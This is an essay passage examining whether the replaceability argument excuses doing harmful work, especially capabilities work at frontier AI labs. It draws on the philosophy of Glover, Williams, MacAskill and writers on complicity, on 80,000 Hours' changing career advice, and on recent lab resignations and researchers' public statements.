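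That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a worried researcher chooses for the whole industry, but the researcher could still be choosing for everyone who worries about AI for similar reasons. Karnofsky already treats these people as a group when he forecasts that AI would slow only slightly if all of them stayed away. He therefore disagrees with his critics mainly about how much the group could achieve. The group may also be larger than it looked in 2025, since 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI.

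Thinking about the group does not always change whether an engineer should leave. Suppose 300 worried engineers work in a field of 3,000, and others would replace half of the work lost when any of them left. The field would lose half an engineer's work if one left, and 150 engineers' work, or 5% of the total, if all 300 did. The effect is 300 times as large, but so is the total sacrifice, so an engineer who thought leaving alone was not worthwhile has no new reason to leave.

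The answer changes when departures have an effect only once enough people leave. If a lab can quickly replace 200 people but not 300, each departure by itself achieves nothing, but 300 at once stop a project. This is another case of overdetermination, and an engineer who considers only the effect of their own departure will miss what the group could do.

People who join or found labs for the sake of safety also have to consider who else is reasoning the same way. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AI to Google, and Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could improve an industry that would exist without it. Each group may have been right about its own effect. But every worried researcher who can raise a billion dollars can use the same reasoning, so the next founder should ask how five more careful labs would affect the race, as well as how one would.

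Engineers who can achieve nothing alone might each pledge to stop capabilities work once 500 colleagues at several labs have made the same pledge. Until then an engineer who signs gives up nothing, and when the pledge takes effect, the labs lose more people than they can quickly replace. Such numbers are possible, since more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter in November 2023, though for a very different purpose. Getting people to keep the pledge would be harder, because if 600 had signed, each of them could again think that one person would make no difference.

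## Whether it is wrong to do harm that would have happened anyway

An engineer who breaks such a pledge may be right that staying on changes nothing. Suppose this is exactly true of an engineer who does capabilities work at a frontier lab. If she had turned the job down, the runner-up would have written the same code just as quickly, and without the job the runner-up does nothing of much importance. Suppose also that the lab is wrong to build its systems, since otherwise she needs no excuse. Her work then does no counterfactual harm, and the first two premises of the replaceability argument hold. Whether she has done anything wrong depends on the third premise, that people deserve blame or credit only for the difference they make.

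### The chemical weapons scientist

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a weapons scientist who agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but correctly says that someone else would do it anyway. Glover pointed out that if this excuse works, it works for almost anything, including being a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, because someone else will always be willing to do it. Few people would take the excuse seriously in those cases, but he thought it was very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results.

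Glover separated the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway from another excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each act counts for its fraction of the total, which he called the principle of divisibility. The principle does not apply to the result of an election, where a vote either changes the winner or has no effect.

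Speeding up AI seems closer to stealing beans than to voting. If 1,000 engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by 300 days, each accounts for about seven hours, and none of them can treat that as zero. But an engineer with an identical replacement could still argue that she makes no difference, because the total would be 300 days without her.

Glover also didn't think it helped to ask "What if everyone did that?" If "that" means taking a harmful job which an equally good candidate would otherwise take, the answer is the same as before. If the description leaves out what other people will do, asking the question can lead to a disastrous choice, such as disarming a country whose enemies keep their weapons.

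Glover himself answered by looking at what else changes when the scientist takes the job. The scientist could do useful research instead, while the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant will only complain about the shortage of jobs. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts the job to do it slowly has to deceive the employer every day, and Glover doubted that people can easily confine habitual lying to one part of their lives. Small effects can also grow. A minor party that looks weak loses votes and then looks weaker, and one resignation from a lab might likewise make the next one easier.

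Glover admitted that such effects don't always count against the job, since the scientist may have no influence, a large family and hardly any other prospects. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's summary for students, explains that his position implies an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong. The engineer might welcome that conclusion, but people with her skills usually have other offers, so for a consequentialist the best argument against her job is the good she could do elsewhere.

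### George and Jim

Two years before Glover's paper, Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, used a similar job to argue that results are not all that matters. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support them, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, though his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to someone without his scruples, who would probably push the research along with greater zeal. That is partly why he wants George to have the job.

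The other case concerns Jim, who is on a botanical expedition when he wanders into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have lined up twenty Indigenous villagers against a wall. The captain picked them at random and is about to have them shot to discourage protests against the government. Because Jim is a guest from abroad, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them, and will then let the other nineteen go. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

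Utilitarians, who want to produce as much happiness as possible, would say George should obviously take the job and Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought they were wrong about George. He supposed they were probably right about Jim, but thought nobody could establish this just by counting lives.

Williams was attacking the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If Jim refuses, twenty people die and he could have prevented it, but he has not made Pedro shoot them, because Pedro acts on his own intentions. Williams objected that utilitarians let other people's plans, including vicious ones, decide what everyone else must do. A man may have built his life around a cause such as opposing these weapons. In Williams's view, expecting him to set it aside whenever someone keener would otherwise take the job is an attack on his integrity, because it cuts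 him off from the convictions behind his actions.

A utilitarian might call George's reluctance squeamish. Williams answered that this charge works only on people who already treat their moral feelings as unpleasant experiences to be weighed, rather than as signs that an act is wrong. Glover replied that such feelings can mislead, as when an atheist with a religious upbringing feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. He also thought we admire people who refuse to take part and then wrongly infer that they were right to refuse. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we could admire his horror of killing even though it had too strong a hold on him. Glover thought we would respond differently if Jim said he was refusing in order to keep his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives.

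If the engineer has a conviction like George's, she has a stronger reason than he does to refuse, because he would at least slow the research a little by taking the job, while she would not slow it at all. But Williams's argument applies only to commitments people already have. An engineer who has never thought much about the dangers of AI gives up no integrity by joining, so the argument gives only worried engineers a reason to refuse. That is an awkward result if the lab really is doing wrong.

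### Taking a harmful job to do good

MacAskill defends taking morally controversial jobs, such as those in petrochemicals, arms or some kinds of finance, in order to give the money away. One objection is that nobody may sacrifice some people to help others, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with her organs. But the surgeon kills someone who would otherwise have lived. Suppose Sophie takes a petrochemical job that another engineer would have taken, and that engineer would have emitted as much carbon dioxide. She leaves nobody worse off, and her donations make other people better off. MacAskill argues that if the world's poorest people understood this, every one of them would want her to take the job. He compares her to Jim, who saves nineteen people by killing one who would have died anyway.

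But a replacement would often have harmed different people. A trader who speculates on wheat can make food prices less stable for the poor. Someone else in her job would have harmed other people through different trades, so some people are worse off because she took the job. MacAskill replies that she doesn't intend this harm, which is a side effect of earning money to help people. If she does less harm than her replacement would have, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he compares her to a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that civilians will die. The good then has to be much greater than the harm, so saving 101 civilians would not justify killing 100 others.

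Software raises the same complication. Two engineers rarely write identical code, so the one a lab hires might leave a flaw that lets criminals attack one hospital, while the runner-up might have left a flaw that exposed a different one. The total harm could be the same, but the first hospital's patients would have been safe if the lab had hired the runner-up.

MacAskill uses two historical cases to test objections to taking controversial jobs. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill argues that people who object to such jobs because of the harm must explain why Schindler acted well, and that those who object on grounds of integrity must explain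 the same about Engels. He thinks a climate campaigner who won't work in oil, even to fund climate projects, may have misunderstood what her own commitment requires.

The examples of Schindler and Engels show that working for a bad organisation can be right, but they do little to justify the engineer's work. Schindler weakened the Nazis and saved people from them, and Engels funded the cause he believed in. The engineer does exactly what her replacement would have done. If she keeps her salary, MacAskill's argument shows at most that her work leaves nobody worse off. His argument supports her only if she gives much of the money away, for instance to safety research that nobody else would fund. She could also imitate Schindler by working badly on purpose, but that would require the daily deception that worried Glover.

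MacAskill does not extend his defence to reprehensible careers, such as being a hit man, for several reasons. He doubts that a morally sensitive person could bear to do such work, and expects that it would discredit the idea of earning money to give away. He also thinks the moral reasons against it that don't depend on consequences are much stronger. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that the replaceability argument does not itself limit which careers it can justify. Plenty of people who do terrible things think of themselves as good, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built schools and health centres.

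In the comments on that post, Richard Yetter Chappell suggested drawing the line at inherently immoral acts, such as gross violations of rights. Replaceability could then justify only jobs that cause harm indirectly. The author replied with the case of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. On Chappell's test, most capabilities work is merely controversial, because making a training run more efficient violates no one's rights. But that test may be too lenient, since each hit man could say something similar about his own dose.

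### Killing someone who is about to die

A simpler version of Jim's case shows why some such limit is necessary. Suppose the captain has only one prisoner, whom Pedro will shoot in a minute, and offers to give $1,000 to a children's hospital if Jim fires the shot instead. The prisoner would be no worse off and the children would be better off, so MacAskill's reasoning about the petrochemical job seems to favour shooting. Most people would call that murder. MacAskill could answer that deliberate killing is different, but then he would have to accept that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off.

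A natural explanation is that Jim and Pedro each have a duty not to kill the prisoner, and Jim still has his duty even if Pedro is ready to break his own. The prisoner could release Jim from it. The killing is far easier to defend in Williams's original case, because the villagers were begging Jim to shoot, and each of them had a 95% chance of surviving if he picked his victim at random.

Glover doubted that shooting a man is any worse than refusing to, knowing that a soldier will then shoot the same man. He argued that calling it worse assumes that doing harm is morally worse than letting it happen, and he was sceptical of the usual arguments for that assumption. But anyone who agrees with him will find it hard to explain why Jim should turn down the $1,000.

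The engineer doesn't kill anyone herself, but she contributes to a system that other people may misuse or that may do unintended harm. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge extends the duty not to harm to people in roughly her position. He argues that weapons designers, even if they never hurt anyone themselves, do wrong when they knowingly provide the means of harm, unless the harm is justified. This principle applies whether or not someone else would have provided those means. It fits weapons better than AI, though, because weapons are made to kill and destroy, while most people use AI models for ordinary work. To apply it to her own case, the engineer would have to know that serious harm was likely and then weigh that harm against the good uses.

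### Taking part in someone else's wrong

Other philosophers think the engineer can be complicit in what the lab does whether or not her own work makes a difference. Parfit located the wrong in the set of acts that together do the harm, while these philosophers start from one person's relation to what others do. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, proposed that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make", as Levine quotes him in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. About 8,000 airmen took part, according to *Overdetermined Atrocities* (2012), and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them.

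In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) applied the idea to American government lawyers who wrote memos defending the abusive interrogation of prisoners after the September 2001 attacks. He thought much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memos, and that officials may have requested some of them to cover what interrogators had already done. He still considered the lawyers morally tainted by the abuse. He argued that an accomplice needs only to have done something that might have helped, like a man who gives a burglar a spare set of tools that the burglar never uses.

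Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, denies that anyone can be complicit without contributing causally. In his view, an accomplice makes a difference through what someone else does. Jensen (2020) raises a related objection, that an intention to take part which has no effect cannot make someone liable for the result.

This dispute matters more for the lawyers than for the engineer, because the lab runs her code. The runner-up would have written the same code but didn't, so any harm comes about partly through hers. The engineer can therefore be a cause of the harm even if it would have happened anyway. Katz makes a similar point about shoppers, arguing that a purchase can contribute to a company's wrongdoing even when the company would have done the same without it. Kutz also grants that a burglar who uses a friend's tools could not have committed that particular burglary without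 them, though he might have committed a very similar one.

Chiara Lepora, of Doctors Without Borders, and the philosopher Robert Goodin take a middle position in *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017). They define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong by someone else. The accomplice doesn't have to want the wrong to happen, but the contribution must at least have been one that could have proved necessary. georgia15, in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, reproduces their example of four marksmen whose bullets reach a man's heart together. No single marksman made a difference, but any one of them would have if the other three guns had jammed.

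Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to, so it is zero for a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. Badness is how wrong the main act was. Contribution includes how close the contributing act was to the harm, whether anyone could undo that act, and how central it was. Lepora and Goodin measure centrality by considering all the ways the wrong could have happened, weighting each by its probability, and taking the share in which the contributing act would have been necessary.

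Suppose that when the engineer accepted the job, there was a 95% chance that someone else would do the same work and a 5% chance that nobody would. Her work was then necessary in about 5% of the ways the harm could have come about, so it was not very central. Its centrality would be zero only if replacement had been certain in advance, not if a perfect substitute merely happened to exist. The formula's second term adds blame if she shares the lab's purposes. An engineer who wants her lab to win the race whatever the consequences deserves more blame than an equally replaceable colleague who wants to pay off a mortgage. The formula can't give an exact answer because shared purpose has no unit of measurement. Oddly, the second term also ignores how bad the wrong is.

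### A founder with a perfect substitute

Suppose a founder starts a frontier lab, and an equally capable team would otherwise have started an identical one in the same month. For a consequentialist, this founder is as replaceable as the engineer, but the founder's choice has much larger side effects. Glover noted that most people attract little attention, but it might have mattered a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell had refused to go along with everyone else. Similarly, a well-known researcher who publicly declined to raise a billion dollars, when they could have, would set an example that a rejected job applicant can't.

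Founders also can't use Williams's distinction between one's own projects and other people's, because a new lab is its founder's own project, while George would be joining a laboratory that others had planned. If founders think AI is dangerous and build it only because rivals would do worse, they resemble Jim more than George. But Jim knew exactly what Pedro would do, and the people at risk had asked him to shoot. Founders have to guess what their rivals will do, usually stand to become rich, and have not asked the people they put at risk.

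MacAskill's trolley comparison supports a founder who would do less harm than the substitute. If the substitute would act identically, the comparison no longer applies, and the only good the founder could do is with the money. Under Forge's principle, the founder is more open to blame than the engineer, because a founder decides what the lab builds and who may use it.

The difference is greatest for complicity. The engineer contributes to a wrong that others have planned, but if building the system is wrong, the founder is one of the people who commit it. Lepora and Goodin hold that people who jointly commit a wrong each bear full responsibility for the outcome and are not accomplices. They also separate people who make a plan from those who only carry it out. In one of their examples, reproduced by georgia15, two scientists work on a nuclear bomb. One helps to plan it, while the other does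 a technical job to someone else's specification for the pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. A founder doesn't become a mere helper because another team has the same plan.

### Choice, blame and repair

Whether someone else would take the job matters more to what the engineer should do than to how much blame she deserves or what she owes afterwards. If a replacement would certainly do the same harm, that harm gives her little reason to turn the job down. She still has to consider what else she could do, the example she would set, whether her convictions allow her to take the job, and how it might change her. MacAskill accepts that people in lucrative jobs can absorb their colleagues' values and stop giving to charity. He suggests that they publicly announce their plans to give, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed.

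Blame depends more on what a person knew and why she acted than on whether the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a researcher took a job at a lab believing that nobody else could do it, and learned a year later that the lab had an equally good runner-up. The discovery means that her taking the job added no harm, but it doesn't improve her motives. Someone who knew about the runner-up from the start at least had a reason to think her choice would leave no one worse off.

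What the engineer is to blame for may also depend on whether her colleagues are at fault. *Being implicated*, an article on when guilt over an outcome is fitting, describes Adam, who knowingly tips a toxic paint solvent into a lake. Many other people have tipped in the same solvent because a normally reliable source told them it was safe, and what they added was enough to kill all the fish many times over. The article concludes that it is fitting to be indignant with Adam for his recklessness, but not for the death of the fish. If the others had also known, it would be fitting to be indignant with each person over the fish. So the engineer could be to blame for the harm itself if everyone at the lab understood the danger, but only for her own recklessness if the others were innocently mistaken.

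What people owe in repair depends on what they did and what they gained from it. The runner-up for the job, who went to work for a bank, would have written the same code but owes nothing for it. Levine writes that the Dresden crews have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm, unlike someone who was at home in Iowa. That connection calls for regret, remembrance, confession and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. An airman who said he didn't care, because he had made no difference to the number of deaths, would be morally defective. Gardner adds that profiting from someone else's wrong is arguably itself a wrong. An engineer whose shares in the lab have made her rich might therefore owe some of the money to people the lab has harmed, even though someone else would have earned it in her place. Founders usually owe more because they have more money to give and more power to change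 what the lab does next.

Repair can also mean trying to limit the damage. Fear of a German bomb had also led the physicist Leo Szilard to press for atomic research. Forge recounts that in June 1945 Szilard and other scientists wrote a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island, but the government ignored it. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle to protect his country and later saw others use it on civilians. Forge thinks the only consolation left to him is to tell young scientists his story and urge them never to do weapons research in peacetime.

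People can owe amends even when they chose well. Reagle notes that Lepora and Goodin, who had humanitarian work in mind, think supplying a warlord can be the lesser evil if the alternative is letting people starve, though they would still call it a contribution to wrongdoing. Jim, too, may be right to shoot and deserve no blame, but still owe something to the family of the man he killed.

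## How career advice about frontier labs has dealt with replaceability

80,000 Hours, which advises people who worry about AI and are thinking of joining a frontier lab, once used the replaceability argument to defend taking harmful jobs. It now says the argument isn't very strong. It still recommends some jobs at the labs, but people who share its worries disagree about whether anyone should take them.

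### From banking to an apology

In the March 2012 article, on investment banking, 80,000 Hours supposed for the sake of argument that banking does harm, and imagined a reader who would give away half of a banker's pay. If this reader turned the job down, someone else would take it, and that person would probably care less about ethics and donate very little. The reader might also be better at the job than the replacement, but 80,000 Hours gave this little weight because it thought the choice between top candidates was close to random. It concluded that the banker would still do some harm, though less than it first seems, and should take the job only with a plan to do something pretty good with it.

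Other early statements were less careful. In a comment under Kuhn's critical post, Todd denied that 80,000 Hours had ever told people their net direct impact in a harmful career was zero. But in the 2015 apology, he acknowledged that 80,000 Hours had occasionally suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

Todd had seen people use the argument to dismiss both the harm done in bad jobs and the good done in good ones. He replied to both uses that some vacancies go unfilled, candidates differ in ability, and a rejected candidate can do other work. He also raised the moral objection to doing harm that someone else would do anyway, and warned that harmful work can damage a person's character or encourage others to follow.

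His main regret was that the simple version might have put people off working at effective organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. He still defended the argument as a reason to donate, since someone who gives away 30% of their income is very probably giving money that charities would not otherwise have received. But he thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

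### Eleven anonymous answers

80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI should take roles that make AI more powerful. It published the 11 replies it received in *Anonymous advice*.

Some respondents firmly opposed such work. One thought it mainly hastens the destruction of everything, and would make an exception only for a cautious team that kept its results strictly private. Another argued that a few very talented people produce much of the field's progress, so a gifted researcher who chooses safety work both slows capabilities and speeds up safety.

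Others thought one person's effect was too small to worry about. One respondent calculated that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would speed up the field by 1/6,000, or about an hour and a half per year, if everyone contributed equally. The respondent thought the skills and influence a worried person could gain were worth far more. This is the excuse that one's share is tiny, which Glover separated from replaceability. It doesn't depend on anyone else taking the job.

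But the calculation underestimates the effect of some researchers. Most conference papers have little to do with frontier models, and another respondent thought work on training large models more efficiently was especially likely to bring powerful AI closer. If a researcher doing that work has as much effect as 100 average authors, they would bring powerful AI about six days closer each year.

Several respondents also warned that a job changes the person who takes it. One said they would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn skills, made friends there, and came to think the risks overblown without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. This matters for anyone who takes a job because they care more than the next candidate, since that difference may shrink every year.

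### The review of lab jobs and its revision

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours drew on the survey in a review of work at leading AI labs. The organization judged that advancing AI capabilities is probably harmful overall, but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It guessed that it was right to sometimes recommend potentially harmful roles, but said it could easily change its mind. The review did not address replaceability.

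The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) dates mostly from August 2024, though it mentions some events of 2025. It answers the claim that harmful work at a lab makes no difference because so many others have applied. It argues that a job offer is a reason to believe the candidate would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, so another good applicant means more work gets done. Finally, it says there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

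80,000 Hours thought in 2012 that top candidates differed only slightly, but by 2024 it saw the differences between them as a reason to refuse a job at a frontier lab. Both views could be right, because exceptional ability probably matters more in frontier research than in an entry-level banking job.

80,000 Hours also argued that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. This argument is less convincing, because people can still use the ordinary economic estimate that Christiano recommended to Kuhn.

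The revised advice is stricter than the original. It recommends safety research, governance, security and work on company safety policies. It tells readers to avoid most other jobs at the labs, including sales, human resources and operations, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good.

Newer material from 80,000 Hours stresses how much lab employees can change, which is nearly the opposite of telling them that someone else would do the same job. A 2026 page, *What should you do next?*, tells them that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". It says OpenAI made clarifications and commitments after employees raised concerns about the company's political activities.

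### Refusing every job at a lab

Software engineers often ask one critic about joining frontier labs, and the critic always advises against it. In the critic's view, most safety work at a lab either helps the company build larger models or gives it an excuse to build them, while the hard problems remain unsolved. The critic also argues that anyone good enough for a lab to hire for research is good enough to do useful research elsewhere. The critic doesn't expect much from people who join to raise the alarm, because labs show their most important secrets to senior staff and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance.

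The critic also challenges the argument that a worried engineer should accept a lab job because the next candidate would care less about safety. The argument assumes that the engineer will be no better than that candidate at making AI more powerful but noticeably better at making it safe, and could do nothing more useful outside the lab, for instance in policy. All of this could be true of someone, but a talented engineer in an ordinary engineering job will probably improve the models and have few chances to make them safer.

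The critic's own case is open to a similar objection. The critic does not expect one more safety researcher to improve humanity's odds much. But a researcher who matters so little is also unlikely to speed up AI much, so taking the job looks more like a waste of talent than a grave wrong. The critic could answer that labs will use whatever research improves their models and ignore the rest. That may be true, but it needs evidence of its own.

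In 2023 another critic complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs such as IT support and product management at OpenAI and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings the critic had flagged and kept most of the others. The critic also opposed safety jobs where staff cannot keep up with the growth of the models, calling them close to ceremonial. A company can point to these employees when it wants to avoid stricter rules or recruit idealistic engineers.

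Someone replied that even a safety researcher whose role is ceremonial might be useful. People who build the models may take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with a worried colleague, and an insider can record the warnings a company ignored. These benefits are real but hard to measure, and they depend on the researcher staying worried.

80,000 Hours can't assess its advice by asking what difference one engineer makes, because its job board has many users and so changes many careers at once. The survey respondent who calculated the share of 1/6,000 made a similar exception for large labs and funders, whose decisions are too big to dismiss as marginal.

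### Taking only safety jobs

Mowshowitz judges a lab job by the work it involves. He thinks it very reasonable to join a lab's safety team after checking that the work is legitimate and won't make the models more powerful. But he strongly disagreed with 80,000 Hours for allowing more than that, and he objected to people building dangerous systems themselves to gain skills or influence.

The best argument for safety jobs at a lab is that researchers there can study stronger models with more computing power than almost anyone outside. On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026, Todd said that labs are also in a great position to put the results into practice, since an idea helps little unless someone gets it into the product. He pointed out that outsiders such as the nonprofit Redwood Research have done important work too.

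Todd also saw a case for having a few worried people inside even a reckless company. The first few opportunities to improve safety are likely to be the easiest, so a small group could achieve a lot before reaching diminishing returns. But he doubted that many people could stand working there. He said those who disagree with a company's mission tend to leave within a couple of years, as nearly all of OpenAI's most worried staff had done.

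People who take these jobs often have only a weak claim to care more than their replacement would. The runner-up for a post on a safety team probably worries about AI too, or would not have applied. The case for taking the job therefore has to rest on being better at the work, or on what the runner-up will do instead. If the runner-up joins another safety group that was short of people, the field gains a researcher, as in Todd's chains of replacement.

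### Helping a more careful lab to win

Some people would take almost any job at a lab they trusted. Wiblin summarises Karnofsky's view as "Anthropic is racing to win while still putting safety first". If so, helping the company succeed is good in itself, and even an accountant there reduces risk. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning for a company that is responsible enough, but warns that commercial pressure pushes all the labs towards similar behaviour.

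The case for working on the models themselves depends most on this argument. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the Anthropic team that trains new versions of Claude. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) called the hire a major coup. That team makes Claude more capable, so its work reduces the risks of AI only if Anthropic's success does. Few people can do this work as well as Karpathy, so he could not easily argue that the next candidate would have achieved the same.

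A safety researcher at the same company needs to trust it less. When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained his move to Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that he was fairly confident people there shared his concerns and would let him work on them. He admitted that the company had given him some special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

Todd did not rule out helping a more careful company win. He thought much of the disagreement over lab jobs comes from different views of how likely a catastrophe is. People who expect one, and see little hope in safety research, want an indefinite pause and think lab jobs make a pause harder to achieve. Those who think AI is coming anyway, and that humanity will probably survive it, see more point in improving the odds from inside the labs. He also told people to question their motives if they conclude that the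 best way to help the world is to join a famous company that pays extremely well.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

When Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he put the chance that companies like it would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought that none of them had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he did not think the medical and economic benefits justified the risk. He wrote that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else would otherwise do it. He added that people can easily misuse this reasoning, for example when they mostly want to be part of the action.

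If Carlsmith is right, the case for building superintelligence now, rather than later, depends entirely on a version of the replaceability argument. A lab that relies on this argument should support any arrangement that would really stop the other labs, because it would then have no reason to build. Carlsmith wants such an arrangement to be in place until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. He also thought that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

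None of this shows that he should work there. He based that conclusion on his fit for the job of designing Claude's character, what he expected to learn, and his belief that Anthropic does more good than harm. The AI industry seemed worse to him without Anthropic, but he noted that the comparison has to include what all its staff would otherwise be doing. He also thought that some people could rightly work at a lab that does harm overall, as long as their own work does good.

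Carlsmith's case assumes that others might well build superintelligence but might not make the contribution he would. Both can be true, but he needs evidence about rival labs to support the first claim and evidence about other candidates to support the second.

He accepted shares in the company for the time being, and acknowledged that anyone who holds them could lose money by deciding in favour of safety. One Anthropic employee replied that this had almost no effect on their own decisions. Another commenter answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. An employee with shares also has a motive to overestimate how easily a rival would take over the work.

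### People who left and people who stayed

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and attacked both companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought researchers could see the dangers clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

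Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he left two months before his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so the company could probably replace him without losing much time. The main effect of his departure was more likely his warning, which had over 115 million views within days. It drew a much larger audience than the same opinions would have from a stranger, because he had worked on the models and had given up money to leave.

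But the question of replaceability applies to warnings too. More than a thousand lab employees had signed the letter on pacing AI in July, and Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic in February, writing that "the world is in peril", according to Global News. Others would have kept warning about AI if Coxon had stayed, so his contribution was to make the warning louder and perhaps earlier. Fortune (2026) said his post would have been more useful if it had told the general public what to do.

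Two colleagues who stayed supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both gave the warning while keeping their jobs, so people can speak out without resigning, although the two might not have said as much that week if Coxon had not resigned.

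### Discounting the good as well as the harm

Anyone who discounts a lab's harm because others would have done it must also ask whether others would have done its safety research, written its policies and given its warnings. Suppose a lab does 100 units of harm by speeding up AI and 40 units of good through this other work, and that others would have done 80% of each. If the founders discount only the harm, they count 20 units of harm against 40 of good and conclude that the lab does 20 units of net good. If they discount both, the good falls to 8 units and the lab does 12 units of net harm.

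Applying the same discount to both sides can make a harmful lab look less harmful, but never beneficial. To do good on balance, the lab must satisfy

(1 − r_b)·B > (1 − r_h)·H

where B is the good it does directly, H is the harm, and r_b and r_h are the shares of each that others would have supplied. With the numbers above, the lab does good only if others would have supplied less than half of the good.

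The replacement rates for capabilities work and safety work may well differ. Customers pay for more capable models, so several companies will build them, while a company earns little by publishing evidence that its own product is dangerous. Companies have more reason to do safety work that also improves a product. Christiano argued that others would soon have developed RLHF, and if so, its contributions to safety and to sales should both be discounted for replaceability.

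People sometimes defend a lower rate for safety by pointing out how few people work on it. Todd estimated that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, compared with 100,000 to a million on making AI more capable. One more person therefore enlarges the safety field by at least 0.05% and the capabilities field by at most 0.001%, a ratio of at least 50. This is a good reason to choose safety work, but it doesn't show that a particular safety job would have stayed empty, because a small field can still have ten good applicants for every post.

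Researchers make the same kind of mistake when they compare areas of safety work. Some dismiss research on preventing large-scale suffering because well-behaved AI systems could do that research later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that the same reasoning should apply to alignment research, since leading labs plan to hand much of that to AI too. The post accepts that alignment work is probably still more likely to make a difference, but argues that people exaggerate the gap.

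Some critics of the labs blame the movement that worries about AI for helping to create OpenAI and Anthropic. One defender answered that, to be consistent, they should also credit the movement with most of the people now working on the risks.

### Whether Anthropic's scaling policy spread

People who discount the good of someone's work at a lab less than the harm usually argue that the likely substitutes care less about safety. 80,000 Hours made the same kind of argument about bankers in 2012, but pointed out that caring matters only when the banker has choices to make. An engineer who carries out other people's plans for training a model has few such choices, while the executive who decides when to release it has many, so the argument is stronger for founders than for most of their staff.

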